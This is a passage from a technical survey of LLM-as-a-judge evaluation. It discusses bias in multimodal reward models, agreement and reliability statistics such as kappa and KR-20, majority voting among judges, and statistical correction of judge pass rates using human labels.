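|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | 52.0 | 57 | 0.44 | +0.17 |
| Open pairs | 90.2 | 26.8 | 82 | 0.67 | +0.96 |
| M-Judger-SFT | 83.7 | 40.6 | 72 | 0.74 | +0.61 |
| M-Judger-RL | 73.2 | 51.4 | 61 | 0.65 | +0.29 |

Fine-tuning on open pairs made the judge pick the shorter answer 82% of the time, up from 57%. The rate rose for all six base models, and for the 4B model it went from 68% to 96%. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the open answers, so the cause is uncertain. Several of the datasets are about hallucination, and longer descriptions have more room for invented details, so the chosen answers there may tend to be shorter.

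Average accuracy on these pairs was almost the same before training on the open data (58.6%) and after it (58.5%), so the change shows only in the two separate scores. The changes in d′ are close to the margin of error, while the changes in c are far outside it.

Adding tree-search pairs to the fine-tuning reversed part of the shift, and M-Judger-RL's result was close to the untrained model's. But M-Judger-RL picked answers with no reasoning far more often than the model fine-tuned on open pairs, which had picked only 41 of the 960. Its preference for short reasoning fell while its acceptance of answers with no reasoning rose, so the two are separate biases, even though M-JudgeBench classifies both as length bias.

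Chen and colleagues claim that reinforcement learning gets more out of a small amount of good data than fine-tuning does. Their comparison can't establish this, because M-Judger-RL had an extra stage of training, and they did not run that stage without tree-search pairs. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests the training method and the data separately, though only for text-only judges. Fine-tuning alone reduced the judges' bias only slightly, and most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning still needed suitable data, since leaving out the data designed to counter bias roughly doubled the bias that remained.

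Other developers have used reinforcement learning to correct one known fault. *OSReward* (2026) describes a judge that decides from screenshots whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. After fine-tuning, the judge's main remaining error was accepting failures as successes, and a short run of reinforcement learning on about 2,900 examples made its errors more balanced. To counter position bias, Zou, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Scoring*, show the judge each pair in both orders and give it a bonus reward only if both verdicts are correct.

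### Training on altered claims about the image

Tree search produces answers that differ in many ways at once. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* changes one visual detail in a correct answer, such as a colour, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. A second version has both the visual mistake and damaged reasoning. The judge has to rank the correct answer first, the one with only the visual mistake second and the one with both faults last.

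The reward is 1 for the right order and falls by a third for each swap of neighbouring answers needed to correct the ranking. If the judge ranks the answer with the visual mistake above the correct one but still puts the damaged answer last, the reward is 2/3. For a complete reversal, it is 0. The researchers built about 3,000 examples to train Flex-Judge, the 7-billion-parameter judge that had often accepted mistakes it could detect.

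After training, the judge failed to prefer the correct answer in 14.3% of pairs with a planted visual mistake, down from 23.5%. Cases where it failed despite correctly answering a direct question about the image fell from 14.1% to 7.6% of pairs, and cases where it had misread the image fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. Training most reduced the more common error, failing to use what the judge could already see. But the test used the same kind of planted mistake as the training, so the judge may have improved less on natural mistakes.

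Training on the altered claims seems to have added little to Flex-Judge's general agreement with people. The researchers trained it in three ways, each with 10,000 examples, and measured how well its scores correlated with human ratings.

| Training data | Reward | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.404 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | Right or wrong on each pair | 0.454 |
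| Altered claims | Right or wrong on each pair | 0.458 |
| Altered claims | Ranking of three answers | 0.476 |

Ordinary pairs account for 0.050 of the total gain of 0.072, the ranking reward for 0.018, and the switch to altered claims for 0.004. Altered claims might matter much more for catching visual mistakes, which is what they were designed for, but the researchers did not report how well the judge trained on ordinary pairs catches those mistakes.

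The Flex-Judge paper also says its trained judge performs comparably to GPT-4o at scoring single answers, with a published average of 0.466 against 0.439. GPT-4o's figure is the plain average of its scores on 14 datasets. Flex-Judge's plain average is only 0.350, clearly below GPT-4o's, so its published figure must come from some other calculation, perhaps one that pools all the answers.

### Training without human preferences

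*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* uses even simpler edits and no human preference labels. A program changes a detail in a web caption, for example replacing "red fence" with "blue fence". Other edits shuffle sentences or attach the end of another caption. The original is treated as the chosen answer and the edited copy as the rejected one. A scoring head learns from these pairs with the pairwise loss while the Qwen3-VL model beneath it stays unchanged, so training the 2-billion-parameter version adjusts only 2,048 parameters.

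The head takes its input from one of the model's intermediate layers instead of the last, which raised the 4B model's score by 5.8 points. The researchers chose the layer based on its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, so the method still uses some labelled data. With the 32B model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, though GPT-5 has since scored 81.7%.

When a training pair is made by changing a detail in one caption, both versions have the same author and style, and usually the same length. The researchers also trained a head the more obvious way, with human captions as the chosen answers and a model's captions as the rejected ones. That head learned to recognise who wrote a caption. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below guessing, and preferred captions with more hallucinations.

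The mathematics shows why the choice of pairs matters so much. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and w the head's weights, so that an answer's score is w·h. With a standard penalty on large weights, the best w is proportional to

the average of σ(−β w·(h⁺ − h⁻)) × (h⁺ − h⁻),

where β is a constant. The head is therefore an average of the differences between chosen and rejected answers, and the pairs that it still tends to get wrong count most. If the pairs differ in colour words, the head learns about colour words. The optimizer used in the experiments doesn't solve exactly this problem, so the formula is a guide to what the heads learn and not an exact description.

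To test the idea, the researchers sorted the edited captions by how much each edit changed the output of CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. They trained one 2B head on the edits with the smallest effect and another on those with the largest. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the heads scored 59.7% and 60.3%, effectively a tie. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a difference of 6.4 points, which is larger than the margin of error of about 4. The head trained on small-effect edits did better on reasoning, by 63.4% to 56.8%, but there are fewer reasoning pairs, so that gap could be chance.

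Models trained on the same pairs can learn opposite length preferences. On Multimodal RewardBench's social-bias questions, where the chosen answer is always "unclear", the 2B head scored 99.8% and the 8B head 18.7%. The 2B head tended to score shorter answers higher, and the 8B head longer ones, though the training was not designed to produce either tendency.

Benchmark scores also poorly predicted which head would be better at picking the best of 16 answers. On a set of hard questions, the 2B head's picks scored 3.6 points higher than the 8B head's, although the 8B head scores slightly higher on VL-RewardBench. Li and colleagues had found a correlation above 0.9 between VL-RewardBench scores and performance on this kind of selection. But they compared judges that write verdicts, and their result may not extend to scoring heads with similar accuracies.

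The most useful training pairs came from the answering models' own mistakes. The researchers collected answers from the models whose output the head would later rank, and used automatic checks to label them right or wrong. A head trained on 3,462 such pairs cut the rate of captions mentioning absent objects by 5.1 points compared with the models' default captions. Heads trained on edited captions had not lowered that rate. The researchers used the same check to label the training data and measure the result, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other ways. The new head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the 2B and 8B heads trained on edited captions, so choosing by benchmark score would have ruled out the only one of the three that reduced hallucinations.

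## What agreement and repeatability statistics say about a judge

The main studies of judges' agreement and repeatability used text-only judges, apart from one set of tests on generated images. The same statistics apply to multimodal judges, but the values may differ.

### Four statistics and a worked example

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Some of it can come from luck, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, explain with two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. These raters would agree on 90.5% of items even if they assigned their labels at random, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

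κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of items one rater gives that label multiplied by the share the other rater gives it. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement equal to chance gives 0.

Suppose an invented judge compares 100 pairs of answers. People called 20 of them ties, but the judge never declares a tie.

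| Human label | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| B is better | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Tie | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Without the 20 ties, the judge agrees with people on 68 of 80 pairs, or 85%, and kappa is 0.70. With the ties included, it agrees on 68 of 100. Chance agreement is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 0.47.

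Test-retest reliability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdicts when it is rerun on the same items under the same conditions. Researchers often report it as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can handle more than two runs. The position flip rate is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the two answers swap places. If the invented judge repeats 98 of its 100 verdicts on a second run but changes 15 when the order is reversed, its raw test-retest agreement is 98% and its flip rate is 15%. Neither statistic uses the human labels, so a judge could score perfectly on both and be wrong about every pair.

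### Why the gap between agreement and kappa looks so large

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on three text-only benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench tests correctness, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one. The researchers ran the judges at temperature 0 and switched off or limited any built-in reasoning.

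On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation". It averaged 38.6 points and ranged from 33.8 to 41.3. They conclude that raw agreement badly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, and correcting for chance cannot produce a gap that large. With two equally common labels, an agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of (0.849 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.70. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie), but going from two labels to three lowers chance agreement to about 0.33, which would raise kappa to 0.77.

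Most of the rest probably comes from ties. When calculating agreement, the researchers left out pairs that people had called ties, but they kept those pairs when calculating kappa. The invented judge has an agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.47 for the same reason.

The other two benchmarks have no human ties, so they can serve as a check. When two labels are equally common, correcting for chance lowers the score by exactly the judge's error rate, so a judge that is right 90% of the time has a kappa of 0.80. The table compares this expected gap between accuracy and kappa with the published gap, averaged over the 21 judges.

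| Benchmark | Agreement (%) | Published gap (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) | Remainder (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1 | 38.6 | 16.9 | 21.7 |
| JudgeBench | 79.1 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 2.8 |
| RewardBench | 91.2 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 1.4 |

The remainder is large only on MT-Bench, so more than half of the headline gap there comes from comparing two different sets of pairs.

The original MT-Bench study shows the same effect. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 66% when they were included. If the labels are equally common, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.70 and 0.49. The gap between the 85% agreement and the 0.49 kappa is 36 points, within the range that Norman and colleagues reported three years later. *Judging the Judges*, which counts ties throughout, found 58% to 71% agreement on MT-Bench,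 with a kappa of 0.549 for the judge that reached 71%.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, notes that large differences in how often judges declare ties also change both raw agreement and kappa. In *Judging the Judges*, recording a tie whenever the judge gave conflicting verdicts for the two answer orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, it lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%, because one answer is always clearly better and a tie is therefore always wrong.

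### What counts as a good kappa

On MT-Bench, a kappa of 0.45 is about what people achieve with one another, even though it sounds poor. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, experts agreed on 63% of comparisons with ties included, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. Without ties they agreed on 81%, so comparing that figure with the kappa that includes ties would show a gap of about 36 points for people too.

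People agree much more on other data. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between human annotators. GPT-4.1's kappa there was 0.792, compared with 0.451 on MT-Bench. On both sets of items, GPT-4.1 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

Kappa can also fail because of how researchers arrange the labels. The standard loader for RewardBench puts every chosen answer first, so the correct label is always "A". Observed and chance agreement are then equal, so every judge has a kappa of 0, even one that is right about every pair. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappas ranged from 0.616 to 0.898, although they had expected the problem to make RewardBench useless.

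Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of AI agents' tool use, found that judges agreed with one another 79.1% of the time with reference answers and 92.6% without them, while kappa rose from 0.419 to 0.559. The paper attributes the increase to prompts that narrowed the range of verdicts rather than to genuine consensus.

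### Rankings that change with the benchmark

A developer might care more about which judge has the highest kappa than about how high it is. The table shows kappas and ranks for five of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) | 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) | 0.879 (4th) |
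| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5th) | 0.283 (20th) | 0.769 (17th) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.440 (13th) | 0.633 (8th) | 0.886 (2nd) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17th) | 0.715 (5th) | 0.834 (10th) |

Llama ranked 15 places lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved at least four places between at least one pair of benchmarks.

Part of this movement is noise. The kappas on MT-Bench span only 0.135, and with 2,391 pairs each kappa has a margin of error of roughly 0.03. Llama and Minimax are 12 places apart on MT-Bench, but their kappas differ by only 0.035, so their order means little. On JudgeBench the kappas run from 0.271 to 0.875. The margins are wider there because it has only 350 pairs, but Llama's low position is still clear.

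The benchmarks also measure different things. A judge may agree with people about which chatbot answers are better but be unable to check a proof or a program. Llama's ranking on MT-Bench would have badly misled a developer who needed a judge of correctness.

### Repeatable judges that favour a position

Norman and colleagues also ran 17 of the judges three to five times on the same pairs, in both orders. The table gives test-retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha.

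| Judge | Test-retest, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench (%) | Flip rate, JudgeBench (%) | Kappa, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9 | 36.7 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2 | 21.9 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 7.7 | 25.3 | 0.283 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1 | 15.6 | 0.715 |

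Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but one of the worst at recognising correct answers. Minimax M2.7 was the least repeatable on MT-Bench but came fifth on JudgeBench. The researchers single out Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash because both had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10 (0.192 and 0.125). They define position bias as how far the share of verdicts for the first answer shown is from 50%.

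Those two values don't fit the stated definition well. If a judge never declares a tie and all its flips favour the first position, it picks the answer shown first in both orders of each flipped pair and in one order of every other pair, so its bias is half its flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B that would be at most about 0.095, half the published value. Separate runs, ties or a different formula might explain the discrepancy, but if the published values are twice what they should be, both judges fall below the 0.10 threshold. The flip rates are better evidence. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on more than a third of JudgeBench's pairs when the answers swapped places.

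*Judging the Judges* found almost no position bias in Gemini 2.5 Flash or four other models, with values of at most 0.04, but it tested for this bias by giving each judge two identical answers. A judge can easily call those a tie, so the test could miss a bias that appears when the answers differ and the choice is hard.

The two studies also disagree about length. Norman and colleagues found no correlation above 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for any judge. On the padded answers in *Judging the Judges*, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for the longer version was 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.40. Padded pairs test length bias more directly because their content is nearly the same, so the low correlations are not a good reason to stop checking for it.

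A judge's repeatability also depends partly on whether developers turn random sampling on. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges with sampling on, and the judges' alphas on MT-Bench were only 0.265 to 0.563. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of items. Turning sampling off makes a judge repeat its verdicts, but it did not make these judges more accurate. On a test of whether summaries are faithful to their sources, Qwen3-32B averaged 79.4% with sampling and scored 79.2% without it.

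### A minimum protocol for testing a judge

Norman and colleagues propose five steps before anyone deploys a judge:

- Report kappa or alpha beside raw agreement, and treat the corrected value as the main result.
- Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Run the judge at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored responses.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
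- If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These checks take little effort, and together they would have exposed the weaknesses of Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The first step would be more useful if developers calculated agreement and kappa on the same pairs and reported the kappa between people for comparison. Developers also need to test position bias on the kind of item the judge will evaluate. Llama passes the fifth step with a position bias of 0.057 on MT-Bench, but its flip rate more than triples on JudgeBench.

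None of the steps tests whether the judge detects when an answer gets worse, and all of them use a single prompt. With only one judge and one prompt, some familiar reliability statistics can depend more on the test answers than on the judge.

### A reliability score that a perfect judge would share

Psychologists often estimate a test's reliability from a single sitting, by checking whether people who do well on one question tend to do well on the others. For right-or-wrong questions, the usual measure is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20. It needs no gold labels, which makes it attractive for judges that mark answers against a checklist:

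KR-20 = K ÷ (K − 1) × (1 − sum of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ s²),

where K is the number of checklist points, pⱼ is the share of answers that receive point j, and s² is the variance of the total marks.

Two invented sets of answers show that KR-20 can be 1 or 0 for a perfect judge, depending on the answers it marks. In the first set, half of the answers contain all ten points on the checklist and half contain none. The judge's total marks have a variance of 25, and KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.5 ÷ 25) = 1. In the second set, a separate coin flip decides whether each answer contains each point, so the variance is 2.5 and KR-20 is 0.

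In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested this with a real judge. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions and chose which of ten points each answer contained, so the correct marks were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers and gave usable output for 180 of them. 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, nearly always because it credited a point that was missing. For example, it gave an answer about refrigerators credit for an expansion valve that the answer never mentioned.

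KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the error-free ones. The two values are this close partly by luck, because independent errors would have lowered KR-20 to 0.470 on average, but the judge's errors clustered within answers and questions, which raised it again. With only 13 questions left in the data, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from −0.073 to 0.074.

Zhu then simulated judges with the same error rate and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 rose from 0.01 for answers of equal underlying quality to 0.68 for the most varied set. A judge with a 10% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.451 on one set of answers, and a judge with a 20% error rate had a KR-20 of 0.457 on a more varied set.

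Two other borrowed statistics had similar problems. The dependability index compares how far the answers' underlying scores lie from a pass mark with how far their observed scores do. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often pass-or-fail decisions would be right if the ten checklist points were a sample from a larger set. The table uses a pass mark of five points for every statistic except KR-20, which does not use one.

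| Statistic | Judge's marks | Error-free marks |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Decisions that match the gold labels | 0.928 | 1 |

The judge scored higher than a perfect marker on two of the three borrowed statistics. On the third, KR-20, the perfect marker scored higher, but by less than 0.001. The perfect marker was clearly ahead only in the comparison with gold labels.

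### Why one judge under one prompt cannot reveal its own errors

Suppose a judge credits every answer about refrigerators with mentioning the expansion valve, whether or not it does. An accurate judge would give the same marks if every answer did mention the valve. Similarly, if a judge is consistently lenient towards one answer, its marks could match those an accurate judge would give a better answer. No calculation on the marks alone can distinguish these errors from accurate marking.

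Repeating a test doesn't reveal errors that the judge makes every time. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Zhu got identical scores on two runs, which gives a reliability of 1.000 whether or not the scores are correct.

Gold labels settle the disagreement and also show which way the judge errs. Claude Haiku 4.5 credited 10.4% of missing points but rejected only 0.1% of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite first.

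Without gold labels, a developer can still follow Zhu's proposal to have a judge mark the same answers under several wordings of its instructions and see how much the marks change. Simulations suggest that three wordings are too few for a precise result. For a judge whose reliability averaged 0.865, the 5th and 95th percentiles of single-study results were 0.667 and 0.988. This method can detect errors that depend on the wording, but a judge that was equally lenient under every wording would still look accurate.

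### Separating the judge from the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the prompt in this way. They give seven judges each prompt in its original form, with typing errors, with extra line breaks, and with some words replaced by synonyms. Item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, then separates the quality of a response from the effect of the wording. The model is

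P(rating is at least k) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here θ is the response's quality as the judge perceives it, and it stays the same across all four versions of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply that version separates good responses from bad ones, and its own cut-off βₖ for each rating.

Choi and colleagues derive two statistics from this. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of quality among responses with the same rating differs between versions of the prompt. Lower is better, and they treat values up to 0.10 as acceptable. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates, and they treat values of at least 0.70 as acceptable.

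Prompt consistency can fail to detect a uniform shift in a judge's ratings. If a new prompt wording lowered every rating by one point, responses that shared a rating before would still share one, so the statistic would not change. But a filter with a fixed cut-off would discard more data.

Marginal reliability depends on how much the responses vary, which is the weakness Zhu found in KR-20. Choi and colleagues say that a low value suggests a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", but their own results seem to conflict with this. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of dialogue on a three-point scale, its marginal reliability was 0.57, below their threshold. When it rated the same dialogues on a five-point scale, the value was 0.95. Varying the prompt shows how much the wording matters, but marginal reliability still does not measure the judge alone.

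The image tests used VIEScore, which has a multimodal judge rate generated or edited images on 11-point scales. Marginal reliability was high, at 0.80 to 0.96, but prompt consistency was poor, at 0.16 to 1.32, and all seven judges failed the prompt-consistency threshold on every image task. Correlations between the judges' ratings and people's were close to zero, compared with 0.2 to 0.5 on the text tasks. The judges could therefore rank images steadily under a fixed prompt without ranking them as people do. The result does not extend to image judges in general, because the tests covered only one method and models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5's ratings on VIF-Bench correlated with people's at 0.76.

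### Replacing the judge

Developers also change the judge, often by upgrading to a newer or larger model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) points out that a score can then change even when the answers stay the same. The new judge may be more accurate, have different biases, or write its verdicts in a format that the software reads differently.

One comparison tested text-only judges of increasing size from the Qwen3 family and successive releases of MiniMax M2 on four datasets. Going from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters raised Qwen3's accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8% and on a sample from Chatbot Arena from 62.5% to 68.8%. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell from 77.9% to 76.9% and from 59.5% to 53.0%. No step from one MiniMax release to the next made a statistically significant difference. A developer who upgrades a judge in the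 middle of a project should therefore re-score some of the old answers with the new judge, because otherwise the effect of changing judges could be mistaken for progress in the model under test.

### Why more votes add little

Another common remedy is to collect several verdicts and take the majority. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five votes is right 94% of the time. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly and found that when it got a pair wrong once, it usually got it wrong again, so its errors were far from independent.

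To model the correlation between votes, they give each pair its own probability q that a vote will be correct. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between votes, and s = 1 ÷ ρ − 1. When ρ is high, most pairs have a q near 0 or 1, and extra votes mostly repeat the first. For the judge that is right 80% of the time, a correlation of 0.7 reduces the accuracy of a five-vote majority to about 81%, from 94% with independent votes.

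The measured correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor example of correlation reducing the benefit of extra votes, because the judge started below the 50% expected from guessing. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, and the 1.9-point rise is within the margin of error for 419 pairs.

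Comparing predictions across all the single-model juries is more convincing. Predictions that assumed independent errors had a median error of 7.8 points on LLMBar and 9.3 points on PandaLM, another set of response pairs. Allowing for correlation reduced these to 0.8 and 0.4 points. Repeated votes can still help a little. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy on summaries by 1.2 to 2.5 points over a single run.

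The mixed juries that Yang and colleagues tested also did worse than they would have if their judges' errors were independent, although using different models might be expected to make errors more independent. In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight untrained judges matched human preferences less well than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on those preferences.

Letting two judges debate produced much larger changes. When Qwen3-1.7B debated with the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. However, the software recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict, and Yang and colleagues kept no record of how often that happened. Some of the gain could have come from verdicts that became readable in later rounds, but nobody can work out how much without the original responses.

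## Using a judge's scores: correction with human labels and its limits

A judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, can be far from the share that are correct. If people label a sample of the answers, a developer can measure how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, then use those error rates to correct the pass rate without changing the judge.

### Correcting a pass rate

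Let the true-accept rate be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the false-accept rate the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The observed pass rate mixes the two:

observed rate = true rate × true-accept rate + (1 − true rate) × false-accept rate.

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-accept rate) ÷ (true-accept rate − false-accept rate).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common something is from imperfect measurements. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the formula for judges and adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling work that shortens the interval.

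In JUPE, Cai and colleagues gave 14 judges the same answers with and without explanations. As an example, the table uses the average rates they measured, in per cent. The last column is the pass rate those judges would give a model that is right half the time.

| Answers shown | True-accept rate | False-accept rate | Difference | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 76.7 | 57.6 | 19.1 | 67.2 |
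| With step-by-step reasoning | 88.3 | 71.4 | 16.9 | 79.9 |

With the matching rates, the formula recovers the true figure of 50% in both rows. Now suppose the developer measures the judge's error rates on answers without explanations, and later uses them to correct the pass rate for answers with reasoning. The result is

(79.9 − 57.6) ÷ 19.1 = 1.17,

so the model appears to be right 117% of the time. An impossible number at least reveals the mistake. A weaker model, right only 20% of the time, would have a pass rate of 74.8% with reasoning attached, and the same mistaken correction would turn this into 90%. Nothing about that number would look wrong.

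The formula therefore needs error rates that hold for the answers under test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments on a scientific paper make a similar point. It measures the judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of comments and applies them to 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs compares two human reviewers, although the larger set includes such comparisons, and the paper calls the transfer of error rates "plausible but untested".

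A judge's error rate on one dataset may not hold for another. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a text-only judge to check whether the items a model recommended were in a catalogue. The judge's error rate was 2.3% for MovieLens (films), 7.5% for Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimator that allows a judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output, but people still have to label outputs of each kind.

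### A small difference means a large error

Even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, the correction magnifies random error because it divides by a small number. Dividing by 0.191 multiplies the sampling error of the pass rate by about 5.2. If the average JUPE judge accepts 67.2% of 1,000 answers, the pass rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the corrected rate has a margin of about 15 points.

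In practice the developer also has to estimate those rates. If people label 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the margin grows to roughly 37 points either way, which makes the result almost useless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in this way when the two rates are close.

This problem is much smaller with a better judge. GPT-5.4 accepted 61 of 70 similar pairs of review comments and 3 of 94 dissimilar ones. These acceptance rates differ by 0.84, so the correction multiplies the sampling error by only 1.2.

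Having few labels of one kind can make the correction unreliable even when a judge makes few mistakes. The recommender study had only three labelled examples of items missing from the MovieLens catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for MovieLens were below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results. It also notes that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have swayed people to agree with it. Labels collected that way make a judge look more accurate than it is, and no formula can remove the effect afterwards.

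### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division altogether. The judge marks a large number of answers, and people mark a small random sample from the same model. The developer then adds the average difference between the human and judge marks to the judge's average:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the labelled answers.

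Suppose the judge accepts 79.9% of the unlabelled answers. Of 200 labelled answers, it accepts 160 and people accept 101. The correction is (101 − 160) ÷ 200, or −29.5 points, so the estimated share of answers people would accept is 50.4%. This corrects for the leniency that explanations caused in the judge, because the labelled answers have explanations too.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of this estimate for N unlabelled and n labelled answers:

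variance = Var(judge's mark) ÷ N + Var(judge's mark − human mark) ÷ n.

Collecting more scores from the judge shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the second requires more human labels. If the judge is poor, the differences between its scores and the human labels vary more than the labels themselves, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. A weighted version of the method keeps a poor judge from making the estimate worse by mixing the estimate with the plain average of the human labels, giving the judge less weight when its scores correlate weakly with those labels.

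The next table compares these methods for a model that is right half the time, using 200 human labels and 1,000 other answers marked only by the judge. It gives approximate margins of error in percentage points, calculated from the rates in JUPE for answers without explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the judge with the largest gap between its true-accept and false-accept rates.

| Method | Average JUPE judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
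|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Correction formula, 100 labels of each kind | 37 | 12 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Adding a thousand verdicts from the average judge to the human labels narrows the margin of error by a tenth of a point. Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts are more useful, narrowing the margin as much as about 65 more human-labeled answers would.

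The correction formula does worst for both judges, but a developer can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for many models, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels for every model. Reusing the error rates is safe only if they are the same for all the models, and JUPE shows that just adding explanations can change them.

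### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues also proved a limit on how many labels a judge can save. They measure the saving with an efficiency factor, the variance from human labels alone divided by the variance with the judge's help. A factor of 2 means that 100 labels plus the judge are worth 200 labels without it. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks, then

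efficiency factor ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²),

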